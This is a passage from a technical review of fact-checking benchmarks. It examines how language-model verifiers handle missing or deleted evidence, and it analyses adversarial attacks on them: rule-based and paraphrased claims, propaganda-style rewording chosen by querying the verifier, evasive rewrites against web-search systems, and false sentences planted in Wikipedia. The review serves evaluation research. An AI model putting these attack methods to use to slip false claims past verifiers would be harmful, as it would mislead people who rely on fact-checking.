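The models recognised that evidence was insufficient in 63% of cases when a date was missing, the highest rate for any part of a sentence, and in 21% when an adverbial modifier was missing, the lowest. Overlooking a missing adverb is often a smaller error. For example, one claim states that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. Evidence that he revised it supports most of the claim, and many readers would probably accept it as sufficient.

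ALBERT was the best of the three models at recognising missing evidence and BERT was the worst. The order reversed when the evidence was still sufficient, with ALBERT the most likely to answer NEI unnecessarily. A test with only insufficient evidence would have made ALBERT look better than it was.

The models sometimes seemed to wrongly label a claim Supported because it shared words with the evidence. One claim was that Atlantic Records originally released Celine Dion's album *Unison*. The shortened evidence gave the original release date but no record company, and BERT still labelled the claim Supported.

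Atanasova and colleagues then retrained the models on examples that a program had made. The program deleted part of the evidence and used what remained as an NEI example if the other two models classified it as insufficient. It also took a distracting sentence that shared words with the claim. It added this sentence to the full evidence to make an example with the original label, and used the sentence alone as another NEI example.

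With this training, BERT's macro-F1 on SufficientFacts rose from 59.51 to 67.18 for FEVER, from 58.15 to 74.98 for HoVer and from 58.51 to 72.93 for VitaminC. The HoVer gain of 16.8 points is the largest in the paper's results table, although the abstract gives 17.8. No model scored lower on the ordinary test sets, where the largest gain was about 2.6 points. The method improves results without human labels, but with a macro-F1 of 67 on the FEVER items, BERT still misses many gaps in the evidence.

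### Learning the wrong sign of missing evidence

Verifiers recognise some kinds of insufficient evidence much more reliably than others. Atanasova and colleagues also replaced each claim's evidence with text from a different claim that shared some of its words. BERT trained on FEVER answered NEI in 82% of these cases without any special training. The result isn't directly comparable with those on SufficientFacts, but it suggests that evidence for a different claim is easier to detect than a gap in relevant evidence.

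In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) used SciFact to examine the problem. They kept the supported and refuted examples comparable across experiments but varied the text paired with the NEI claims. One version used a fixed placeholder indicating that there was no evidence. Others used unrelated text or passages that were closely related to the claim but did not settle it.

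DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, had an F1 of 1.000 on NEI claims when both training and testing used the placeholder. When it was tested on the related passages instead, its F1 was zero because it never answered NEI. RoBERTa and SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, failed in the same way, and the failure occurred in all five training runs of each model. The models had learned to recognise the placeholder, a more extreme form of the weakness in the 2018 FEVER network trained on random sentences.

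The researchers also had 54 test passages that people had confirmed were related but insufficient. DeBERTa classified none of them as NEI after training with placeholders, 21.6% after training with unrelated text, and 91.5% after training with a balanced mixture of all kinds of NEI evidence. The set is too small to compare similar scores, but these differences are far larger than chance would explain.

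A language model can lose this ability through training. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, recognised 96.3% of the 54 passages. This was partly because it overused the NEI label, giving it to 45.3% of all test items when the correct share was 34.5%. It recognised 1.1% after fine-tuning with placeholders and 85.6% after fine-tuning with the mixture. The mixture also reduced its share of NEI answers to 34.3%, so it was distinguishing the three labels better rather than just answering NEI often.

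Missing evidence remains a problem for systems that search for their own evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

### Removing the cited evidence round by round

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a claim with a numbered list of sentences and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating the deletion four times. Every claim in the test was originally Supported or Refuted, so a model that had cited all the relevant evidence should have switched to NEI after the first deletion.

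For example, a Llama model first cited the sentence that supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After that sentence was removed, the model could keep its verdict only by citing something that didn't support the claim or by citing nothing.

Deng and colleagues calculate three scores from the verifier's accuracy in each round. Here *a*₀ is the accuracy with all the evidence, and *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the accuracies after each deletion, measured against the original verdict. Immediate sensitivity is 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀, the share of accuracy lost after one deletion. End-state retention is 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀, the share lost after four, so despite the name a high score means that little accuracy is left. Ideal offset is 1 minus the average of *a*₁ to *a*₄. Higher scores are better on all three.

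GPT-4o-mini, for instance, was 87.24% accurate on FEVER with all the evidence and had an immediate sensitivity of 54.91%. It therefore kept 45.09% of its accuracy, and 0.4509 × 87.24% is 39.3%. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table for FEVER, where low accuracy after a deletion is the desired result:

| Verifier | All evidence | After one deletion | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
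| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with REAL | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that language models used without fine-tuning rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, but the table doesn't support so strong a claim. Three of the four such models lost more than half of their accuracy after one deletion, and two had almost none left after four. But GPT-4o-mini and the small Llama model kept a substantial share of their verdicts, which is a good reason to test each model separately. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the experiment includes none of the leading models of 2026.

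Larger models may not solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues cite question-answering experiments in which small models often abstained or made mistakes even with enough context, while large ones tended to answer when they should have abstained.

The fine-tuned Llama model has the highest accuracy with all the evidence, but its verdicts hardly change when the cited sentences are removed. Memorized facts are not the only possible explanation. Deng and colleagues left NEI (not enough information) claims out of their data, so ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to choose only between Supported and Refuted. Training on all three labels might have made its verdicts more sensitive to missing evidence.

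Their own method, REAL, supplies those examples. It trains the model on each claim twice, once with all the sentences and the original verdict, and once with the gold evidence removed and NEI as the right answer. This trains the model directly on what the test measures, but the effect carried over to other subjects. After training on FEVER alone, the model had an immediate sensitivity of 92.19% on SciFact, 95.58% on the climate claims of Climate-FEVER and 92.64% on the COVID-19 claims of Check-COVID.

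Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, REAL had little effect on accuracy with complete evidence for three of the datasets, but on Climate-FEVER accuracy fell from 84.45% to 74.86%. The model may have learned to answer NEI too often on that dataset, which the three deletion scores would not penalise.

### Redundant evidence or memory

A model can be right to keep its verdict after some evidence is deleted, if the remaining text still supports it. For example, if the opening line of Akshay Kumar's page were deleted, the remaining film credits would still justify Supported for the earlier claim that he is an actor. A tester who counted that verdict as recall from memory would wrongly penalize a model that had used the remaining evidence.

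The most reliable solution is to have people read the remaining evidence. When the SufficientFacts annotators judged the evidence still sufficient, they also chose a reason. They marked the deleted text as irrelevant in 692 of the 3,000 items and as repeated in the remaining text in 83. Repetition was more common when whole sentences were deleted (67 of 1,200 items) than when parts of sentences were (16 of 1,800). The 430 unjustified verdicts described above exclude all these cases, so redundancy can't explain those verdicts unless the annotators overlooked it.

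Qiu and colleagues made a similar check, in which two annotators read 250 related passages that an automatic procedure had selected as insufficient. They rejected 10.8% of the passages because they supported or refuted the claim, were ambiguous, or were otherwise invalid. Without that check, a model could have lost points for correct answers on some of these passages.

Deng and colleagues repeat the deletion instead of using human readers. If a second sentence also supports the claim, the verifier should cite it in the next round, after which it is deleted too. Accuracy after four deletions is therefore better evidence that the verifier is answering from memory than accuracy after one. But the procedure deletes only what the verifier cites, and Llama's first citations covered 69.4% of the gold evidence, so some of what it needed may have remained in the text. For training with REAL, the researchers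 used three language models to find evidence that annotators had missed, and kept the sentences that most of the models chose. They acknowledge that redundant evidence may still affect the results.

After four deletions, GPT-4o-mini still gave the original verdict on 19.0% of FEVER claims but on less than 1% of SciFact claims. The model may have answered some FEVER claims from memory, since a model is more likely to remember facts about popular Wikipedia subjects than findings from particular scientific papers. The difference could also arise if Wikipedia pages repeat their main facts more often than scientific abstracts do.

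Deng and colleagues also looked inside the Llama model for signs that it was relying on memory. They recorded its internal state when it judged a claim without evidence, then measured whether deleting evidence moved its state toward the recorded one. It did on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID, though less in the REAL-trained version. This suggests reliance on memory, but deleting evidence also makes the input more like one without evidence, which could account for some of the movement.

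A model's answers to the claim alone are easier to interpret. Atanasova and colleagues found that without any evidence, BERT trained on HoVer still gave a definite verdict on 36% of the SufficientFacts items, while the models trained on FEVER or VitaminC did so on fewer than 4%. Memory and the claim's phrasing therefore seem to explain few of the failures on those two datasets. But placeholder experiments by Qiu and colleagues show that a model can learn to treat an empty evidence field as a sign of NEI, and such a model might still use its memory when the field contains related text.

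Changing a fact avoids the problem of redundancy. VitaminC gives the verifier only one sentence of evidence, so no second copy of the old fact can justify the old verdict. If the verifier still concludes that Beaverton has fewer than 90,000 inhabitants when given the new estimate, it may have memorized the old figure, misinterpreted the new one or relied on the claim's wording.

### Poorer evidence in four languages

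Evidence can also deteriorate in several ways at once, and many claims circulate in languages that models handle less well. Shah, whose English results appeared earlier, tested two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as verifiers on 190 professionally checked claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article from which GPT-4o-mini had removed sentences that gave away the verdict.

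Shah degraded the articles in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences closest to the claim, altering details in those sentences, and replacing sentences with unrelated ones in the same language. Each method had a milder version affecting 40% of the relevant sentences and a more severe one affecting 70%.

Altering important details, a form of deliberately false evidence, hurt performance the most. The milder changes tell us more about how models handle ordinary gaps in evidence. On the German claims, Llama's accuracy was 70.53% with the original articles, 49.47% after the milder random deletion and 66.84% after the milder replacement with unrelated sentences. The difference is surprising because both procedures remove genuine evidence. Deletion may have the larger effect because a visibly shorter article makes the model more likely to answer "Not Enough Evidence".

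As with the English results, a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model misread the evidence, because nobody checked whether the remaining text still justified "refuted". An unchanged verdict after random deletion doesn't show that the model ignored the evidence either, since a fact-checking article may make its main point several times.

Shah states that only refuted claims counted towards accuracy, and 109 of the 190 German claims were refuted. But the reported German percentages correspond to whole numbers of claims out of 190, not 109, so it is also unclear how the other 81 claims affected the results.

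Two stronger language models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, also rated the verifiers' explanations. For Llama's English answers, DeepSeek's rating fell from 19 out of 25 with the original articles to 15.5 after the most severe alteration of details, a much smaller drop than the drop in accuracy described earlier. Shah suggests that the ratings underestimate the damage. But the judges assessed only how well the verifier used the evidence it was given, so a verifier that followed an altered article could deserve a good rating for its reasoning and still have its verdict marked wrong.

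The differences between languages were large even with the original articles:

| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.00% | 58.42% |
| German | 70.53% | 63.68% |
| Greek | 24.74% | 46.84% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.21% | 51.05% |
| Romanian | 17.89% | 34.21% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.53% | 42.63% |

The label counts differ between the languages, so the four sets can't contain the same claims, and some of the gap may come from harder claims. The translations are a better comparison because the claims stay the same. Translating the Greek claims with GPT-4o-mini raised Llama's accuracy by more than 39 points, compared with about four for Qwen, which had done much better on the original Greek. Much of Llama's failure on Greek therefore seems to come from the language rather than the content of the claims. Its accuracy on the translated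 Romanian claims was still almost 30 points below its English result, which could reflect translation errors, harder claims, or both.

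## Attacking the claims and scoring the attacks

Rewriting a claim without changing the evidence can accidentally change the correct verdict. Cen (2026), in *AtomEval*, gives the example "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010", which is refuted by evidence that the film is from 2007. A language model rewrote the claim to mislead a verifier, but it changed the year to 2007 and added a rumour that filming took place in 2005. A verifier that no longer answers Refuted hasn't clearly made a mistake, because the false statement is gone. A simple count of changed verdicts would still record a successful attack.

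In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues proposed two scores that account for such errors. They call an adversarial item correct if it is grammatical, has the right label and follows the task's rules. For example, FEVER's rules require a claim to name its subject directly, so a claim about "him" is incorrect even if its label is right. An attack's correctness rate is the share of its items that meet all three conditions.

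### Potency and resilience

Potency measures an attack, and resilience measures a system. In the formulas below, *c*(*a*) is the correctness rate of attack *a*, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the score of system *s* on the items from that attack, on a scale from 0 to 1:

Potency of attack *a* = *c*(*a*) × the average of [1 − *f*(*s*, *a*)] over all systems *s*

Resilience of system *s* = Σ [*c*(*a*) × *f*(*s*, *a*)] / Σ *c*(*a*), summed over all attacks *a*

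Thorne and colleagues used the FEVER score for *f*, so a system fails on a Supported or Refuted claim if either its verdict or its evidence is wrong. They tested six systems from the 2018 competition (the four best entries and two baselines) against three kinds of attack.

The first attack uses 61 manually written rules that restate or negate FEVER's most common sentence patterns. One original claim is that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. He produced it, so the claim is labelled Refuted. One rule changes the claim to "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt", which is still Refuted. Another inserts "not", which changes the correct label to Supported. The second attack, SEARs, makes small wording changes that an automatic search has found to alter a model's verdicts. The third paraphrases claims automatically with synonyms and machine translation.

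| Attack | Raw potency | Correctness rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| None (unmodified FEVER claims) | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs, most potent version | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| Automatic paraphrase | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

Raw potency is the average reduction from a perfect score, before any correction. The six systems averaged 36.84% on the rule-based claims, which gives a raw potency of 63.16%. Multiplying by 0.895, the share of those claims that were correct, gives 56.53%. Paraphrasing had a slightly higher raw potency, 65.64%, but only 34% of the paraphrases were correct, which reduces it to 22.32%. Many paraphrases had grammatical errors, used a synonym for the wrong sense of a word or replaced a name with a pronoun. SEARs often changed "a" to "the" or deleted "only", which can change what a claim means. The hand-written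 rules also failed sometimes. One turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

Potency also counts errors that systems make without an attack. In the second row of the table, unmodified claims have a potency of 43.46%, higher than that of either automatic attack. The rules have a potency of 56.53%, but they raised the failure rate by only about 18 points compared with unmodified claims.

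The correction for incorrect items is also approximate. The system scores cover both correct and faulty items, so multiplying by the correctness rate assumes that systems fail equally often on each. Since two-thirds of the paraphrases were faulty, the share that were correct and that a system still got wrong could be anywhere from zero to 34%. For the hand-written rules, the range is only 53% to 63%. The correctness rates come from samples of about 100 items per attack, so the 34% rate for paraphrases could easily be off by nine points.

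Papelo's entry from the 2018 competition shows how resilience is calculated. It scored 56.36% on the rule-based claims, 58.26%, 62.66% and 68.67% on three versions of SEARs, and 44.24% on the paraphrases. The corresponding correctness rates were 0.895, 0.625, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.34. Resilience is the average of the scores weighted by the correctness rates, which is 58.66% for Papelo. The three versions of SEARs account for more than half of the weight, so resilience depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes.

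Papelo had the highest resilience of the six systems, ahead of NSMN, the 2018 winner, which scored 51.09%. This was partly because Papelo answered NEI to most of the rule-based claims. A system needs no evidence to score on an NEI claim, so these answers protected Papelo's score when its retriever failed. High resilience can therefore come from answering NEI often as well as from understanding reworded claims.

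Comparing each rewritten claim with its original measures an attack's effect more clearly than potency does. NSMN's label accuracy was 70.27% on the original claims and 50.35% after the rules changed them. ESIM, the older inference model, fell from 83.58% to 60.66% even with gold evidence, and most retrievers found only slightly less of the gold evidence than before, so the rules mainly affected the verifier. Negated claims caused a larger drop than restated ones for every system except Athene's, which switched to labeling most of the altered claims Supported.

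### FEVER 2.0

The second FEVER competition applied these scores to attacks from outside teams. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, describe its three phases:

- In the build phase, teams trained systems on the original FEVER data and gave the organisers working copies. Three new systems qualified, and the four best from 2018 took part for comparison.
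- In the break phase, teams wrote up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally among the three labels. They could try out 50 claims at a time, twice a day, and see the FEVER scores of eight systems. The organisers checked the correctness of every submitted claim.
- In the fix phase, teams received half of the adversarial claims and used them to improve a system. The other half formed a blind test set.

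The balance rule disqualified Papelo's attack, which contained only NEI claims. A system that always answered NEI would have had a perfect score on it. The organisers reported its potency but left it out of the resilience scores, which were as follows:

| System | FEVER score on ordinary claims | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| UCLMR | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 35.82% |
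| CUNLP | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC (NSMN) | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 19.63% |
| 2018 baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

Papelo was again the most resilient, although six of the other seven systems had a higher FEVER score. DOMLIN, a new system based on BERT, led on ordinary claims by more than a point and was only 1.5 points behind Papelo in resilience. The blind test had 1,180 claims, so sampling error alone could explain a gap that small. More importantly, all the scores are low. On a balanced test, a system that answered NEI every time would have a resilience of about 33%, better than five of the eight systems.

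The qualifying attacks differed greatly in size. This table combines the official results with the claim counts and raw potencies from Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020), in *DeSePtion*, a paper by members of the CUNLP team:

| Attack | Claims in the blind test | Raw potency | Correctness rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 79.97% | 84.81% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP | 501 | 68.51% | 81.44% | 55.79% |
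| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 79.66% | 64.71% | 51.54% |
| Organisers' rules | 498 | 60.34% | 82.33% | 49.68% |

TMLab's figures don't quite agree, since 0.8481 × 79.97% is 67.82%, but the team would come first with either number. TMLab generated most of its claims with GPT-2, an early language model, and people then labelled them and added evidence. The resilience formula weights each attack by its correctness rate, regardless of how many claims it contains, so TMLab's 79 claims counted slightly more towards every system's resilience than CUNLP's 501.

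CUNLP was the only team to enter the fix phase. Its repaired system had a resilience of 36.61%, a gain of 3.69 points, and its FEVER score on ordinary claims rose by 1.72 points to 68.80%, whereas some of the remedies for claim-only bias had reduced performance on ordinary claims. But CUNLP designed the repair around its own attacks, so the gain in resilience doesn't show how well the system would handle new kinds of attack.

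### Claims that require more reasoning

Hidey and colleagues chose their attacks to resemble the difficulties of real fact-checking. Some of their claims could be checked only with a second Wikipedia page. For example, they extended a claim about the film *The Nice Guys* to say that its director was a Danish screenwriter known for *Lethal Weapon*. A system has to find out that Shane Black directed the film and then check his page. In other claims they replaced a date with an equivalent expression, such as "4 years before 2005" for 2001, or with a range of years.

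Their hardest claims combined both demands. One stated, in effect, that Indiana became a state during the lifetime of the territory's first governor. To check this, a system has to identify the governor as William Henry Harrison, find that he died in 1841 and that Indiana became a state in 1816, and compare the two years.

The NbAuzDrLqg team wrote claims about the areas and sizes of geographic regions. To check them, a system had to link several comparisons, such as inferring that A is larger than C because A is larger than B and B is larger than C. TMLab also submitted a few claims that reworded Wikipedia sentences with terms taken from unrelated texts.

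The organisers averaged the results of the eight systems on the claims that they had judged correct:

| What the claims tested | Claims | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from several pages | 130 | 51.64% | 31.54% |
| Altered dates | 94 | 34.18% | 27.53% |
| Order of events on different pages | 24 | 24.48% | 8.33% |
| Comparisons of area and size | 38 | 16.12% | 0% |
| Wikipedia sentences in borrowed terms | 9 | 43.06% | 0% |

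The last two rows have a FEVER score of zero even though some labels were correct. Eight systems judging nine claims make 72 predictions, so an accuracy of 43.06% means 31 labels were correct. For the comparisons, the same calculation gives 49 correct labels out of 304. None of the correct labels came with a complete set of gold evidence. They must all have been Supported or Refuted, because a correct NEI would have earned a point without evidence.

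For the reworded sentences, retrieval is the likely cause, because the claims no longer shared distinctive words with the sentences that supported or refuted them. Some of the correct labels may have been guesses. A system may also have found valid evidence that the attackers hadn't listed, a problem that also affected the original FEVER data.

Neither zero proves that the systems could never handle such claims. A system that solves a quarter of the reworded sentences would still have about a 7.5% chance of failing on all nine. The 38 comparisons are stronger evidence, but they all came from one team's templates and may all be hard for the same reason.

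CUNLP's repair had mixed results on these types of claim. On its own development claims, hand-written rules for comparing dates helped raise label accuracy on altered dates from 30.99% to 53.52%. On claims that needed several pages, evidence recall rose from 29.07% to 45.35%, but label accuracy fell from 55.81% to 33.72%. Hidey and colleagues suspect the model had learned a bias in the claims or labels. The FEVER score for claims about the order of events on different pages was zero before and after the repair.

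All these systems predate current language models, which are much better at arithmetic and combining facts. The attacks are still a useful record of what FEVER's short, single-fact claims leave out.

### Typing errors and other small changes

In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) applied 16 kinds of small change to FEVER claims and left the evidence untouched. The changes include misspellings, repeated words, numerals written as words, and letters replaced with similar-looking symbols. In one example, "LinkedIn is based in Russia" becomes "Liknedin is based in russia". They tested BERT and three openly available language models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, on 9,999 claims with equal numbers of each label. They prompted the language models in three ways, asking for a verdict directly, giving a few worked examples first, or asking for step-by-step reasoning. They conclude that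 neither BERT nor the language models are resilient to minor changes.

Under the 2019 definition, most of the misspelled claims would count as incorrect because they are ungrammatical or contain typing errors, which is why Thorne and colleagues ruled out such attacks. The exclusion makes sense for a benchmark of well-formed claims but not for a public service, whose users will make typing errors and expect it to work anyway. A more serious problem is that an attack can change a claim's meaning. One of Mamta and Cocarascu's own examples replaces "good" with its synonym "nice" in the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard*. No film has the new title, so a verifier may be right to reject the new claim.

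Leite and colleagues tested similar changes to compare them with their own attack. RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER with gold evidence fell from 94.3% to 86.9% with typing errors and to 84.5% with synonyms. For a version of Llama-3-8B trained on FEVER, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.7% with typing errors and to 81.5% with synonyms. Their main attack caused much larger losses.

### Persuasive rewording

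That attack uses a language model to reword claims in the style of propaganda, for example with slogans, appeals to patriotism or deliberate vagueness. Leite and colleagues reworded each claim once for each of 15 persuasion techniques. The verifiers could answer only true or false, as in the tests on unaltered claims.

They report two conditions. In the "Blind" condition, the attacker chooses a technique at random, so the result is an average over all the versions. In the "Oracle" condition, the attacker can query the verifier and chooses, for each claim, the version that makes the wrong answer most probable. "Oracle" here refers to the attacker's access to the verifier, whereas Thorne and colleagues used the word in 2019 for a verifier with perfect evidence. The results below use gold evidence in both conditions, and only the attacker's choice differs.

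| Verifier and dataset | Original claims | Random technique | Most damaging version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVER | 90.3% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B, FEVER | 91.4% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B without training, FEVER | 89.3% | 77.1% | 15.3% |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral-7B, FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 76.5% | 21.6% |
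| Llama-3-8B without training, FEVEROUS | 78.2% | 69.1% | 14.6% |

Leite and colleagues required the new claims to keep the same label, but not exactly the same meaning. An annotator judged 30 versions for each technique against the gold evidence, without seeing the original claims. The researchers started with 23 techniques and dropped eight that preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer. Of the 450 sampled versions from the remaining 15, 90.22% kept their label, 1.56% reversed it and 8.22% had become too vague or subjective to check.

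Those invalid versions can't explain the whole effect of a random technique. Even if RoBERTa had failed on all of them, they would account for less than 10 points of its 18-point drop on FEVER. The Oracle results are harder to interpret, because an attacker who always picks the most damaging version will tend to pick invalid ones. If each version had an independent 9.78% chance of being invalid, about 79% of claims would have at least one invalid version among the 15. The true share is probably lower, because some claims are harder to reword than others and would have more of the invalid versions. The annotator's sample doesn't show how often the attacker picked an invalid version. The Oracle figures are therefore a worst case that overstates the effect of valid rewording. They also can't be compared fairly with the results for typing errors, since each of those attacks had only one attempt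 per claim.

One published example seems to rest on a labelling error in FEVER. The original claim is that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, and FEVER labels it Refuted. The claim looks correct, because the gold evidence describes the album as her fourth studio album and third major-label record. RoBERTa rejected the original claim but accepted a version with an added appeal to "true fans of American music" to recognise the fact. The study counts this as a successful attack, although the verifier appears to have corrected its verdict.

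The direction of the errors matters more in practice than the overall drop in accuracy. A randomly chosen technique made RoBERTa accept only 7.0% of the false FEVER claims it had previously rejected, but reject 39.2% of the true claims it had previously accepted. On FEVEROUS, the figures were 3.9% and 44.9%. A randomly chosen technique would therefore usually fail to get a false claim past this verifier. Some of the rejected true claims may have become so vague that the correct label was NEI, which the verifiers couldn't give.

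Vagueness was the most effective technique for getting false claims accepted. In one example, a claim that a bird's eggs take 50 days to hatch, when the evidence gives about 30, was changed to "approximately one and a half months". Vague wording made RoBERTa accept 38% of the false FEVER claims it had previously rejected, and 15% of those from FEVEROUS. Attempts to change the subject or discredit a person had almost no effect when the verifier had gold evidence.

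Vague claims also made evidence harder to find. On FEVER, they reduced the share of gold evidence pages among the top five results by 53 points for BM25, which matches words, and by 42 points for Contriever, which compares meanings. The average reductions across all techniques were 17 and 8 points. A system that must search for its own evidence could therefore do worse than the results in the table, although Leite and colleagues tested retrieval and verification separately.

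### How often rewriting changes the claim

Cen required a rewritten false claim to make the same false statement as the original, a stricter standard than Leite and colleagues applied. Language models that were given the evidence rewrote FEVER claims, and annotators judged 420 of the rewrites. They found 217 (52%) invalid. Some had lost or altered the central fact, and others were about a different subject or were self-contradictory.

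The two groups used different standards and methods of rewriting, so the difference between 52% and the roughly 10% that Leite and colleagues found doesn't mean that one group annotated badly. A claim can keep its label after its meaning has changed. If a claim that a 2007 film dates from 2010 were changed to 2011, its label would still be Refuted, but the verifier would be checking a different statement.

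Cen's proposed solution, AtomEval, uses a program to split both versions of a claim into small facts and compare them. A rewrite fails if one part of a fact, such as its subject or object, has changed while the others match, and it loses points for less severe damage. This check substantially lowered the measured success rate of attacks on a Llama-3-8B verifier in nearly all the settings tested. The program detected about 82% of the changed relations that annotators found, but only 61% of the internal contradictions. It can reduce human checking, but some contradictory claims would still count as successful attacks.

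### Systems that search the web

The experiments above used Wikipedia or supplied the evidence directly. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three fact-checking systems that combine a language model with live web search. Its 1,642 claims came from MOCHEG, a collection of real-world claims, and were almost evenly split between true and false. A program based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rewrote each claim over several rounds, using indirect descriptions, extra background and more complicated sentences to make it harder to search for or reason about. The program refined its rewrites against a substitute system before the researchers tried them on the three targets, so the attacker needed no inside knowledge of those targets.

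They compared these rewrites with four of the spelling and symbol changes from FactEval:

| System | Original claims | Most damaging spelling or symbol change | Rewritten claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2% | 51.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6% | 53.7% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so LEMMA and DEFAME were close to chance on the rewritten claims. The paper's headline result, a fall from 78.7% to 53.7%, is for DEFAME, which had the largest drop. HiSS has no result for the change that replaces letters with digits and symbols, because it declined to judge many of the distorted claims. Declining may have been the right response, since Ou and colleagues found that people also had trouble reading such text.

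Their checks on meaning combined automatic comparisons of the old and new claims with human review of doubtful cases. During rewriting, the two claims had to imply each other, but the final check required only that they not contradict each other. A rewrite can pass that final check and still say something different, especially if it adds speculative phrasing, which was one of the strategies. When only rewrites that passed the final checks are counted, the attack succeeded on 19.5% of claims against HiSS, 18.8% against LEMMA and 31.4% against DEFAME.

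Ou and colleagues also tested removing the meaning check from the rewriting stage on the substitute system. The share of rewrites that changed the verdict rose slightly, from 42.1% to 43.3%, but the share that also passed the final checks fell from 36.6% to 23.1%. Without the meaning check, almost half of the apparent successes were invalid, compared with about one in eight with it.

The substitute system was 90.5% accurate on the original claims, partly because its search often found published fact-checks that contained both the claim and its verdict. Its accuracy fell to 57.4% on the rewritten claims. Some of that drop may have occurred because the search no longer found those fact-checks, rather than because the system judged evidence less well.

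## Setting the terms of an attack on the evidence

Before altering any evidence, a tester has to decide which verdict will count as right, because the verdict that fits false evidence may differ from the one that fits the facts. When only the claim changes, the tester can check the new wording against the original evidence.

### When following the evidence is the error

Schuster and colleagues paired the true claim that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers, his basketball team for 13 seasons, with an altered sentence saying that he "played for the Giants and no other team". In the Symmetric test set, the right verdict is Refuted because the sentence contradicts the claim. If someone planted the same sentence in Wikipedia to discredit the claim, the right verdict would be Supported, and the attack would succeed if a verifier answered Refuted.

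A verifier given only the text receives the same input in both tests, so its answer must be wrong in at least one of them. An answer of "not enough info" (NEI) is wrong in both. If a tester scored one set of such pairs under both rules, no model's two accuracies could add up to more than 100%.

To tell a genuine update from a forged edit, a system needs information beyond the sentence itself. A date can help when the facts have changed, as they did when Simona Halep won Wimbledon. But a forged edit is also newer than the text it replaces, so a recent date doesn't show that a change is genuine.

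Other documents are more useful. Pages about the Lakers and their other players should mention Johnson's years with the team, contradicting a lone sentence about the Giants. A genuine change such as Halep's title should soon appear on several pages. Planted texts can also contradict one another. Abdelnabi and Fritz planted sentences crediting the 1997 film *Soul Food* to Columbia Pictures instead of Fox 2000 Pictures. Three of them named the same studio but gave release dates in 2004, 2009 and 2012. A system that checked the dates would have had good reason to distrust all three.

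Abdelnabi and Fritz also recommend that systems consider where evidence comes from and look for independent sources. This works only if the sources are independent and the attacker hasn't tampered with all of them. In the Croatian Wikipedia case, a second page from the same encyclopedia might have had the same bias.

Abdelnabi and Fritz, like Du and colleagues, keep the original FEVER label as the right answer after they alter the corpus. That is reasonable for a false sentence about Johnson, but less so in two other cases. If an edit removes the only sentence that supports a claim, NEI is the correct label for what remains, so the attack succeeds even though the verifier has made no mistake. The second case involves claims that were NEI from the start, some of which may be true. If someone adds a sentence supporting such a claim, FEVER's own rule would change the label to Supported, and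 the added sentence might even be accurate.

Abdelnabi and Fritz argue that systems still behave wrongly in such cases, because human fact-checkers don't base a verdict on one piece of evidence or trust evidence merely because it is plausible. This criticism is fair for a complete fact-checking system, but less so for a verifier that receives five sentences from a single corpus and cannot check them.

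### Targets and access

The 2019 evaluations described earlier in effect treated Wikipedia as unalterable. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, changed only the claims and kept the original evidence, which saved them from annotating new evidence. Their reason was practical, and they did not argue that Wikipedia was safe from tampering. A tester who does alter the corpus needs a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, can change and knows. Abdelnabi and Fritz proposed one with several parts, and the following table shows how some of their alterations fit into it:

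| Change to the evidence | Target | Access | Context kept | Original verdicts |
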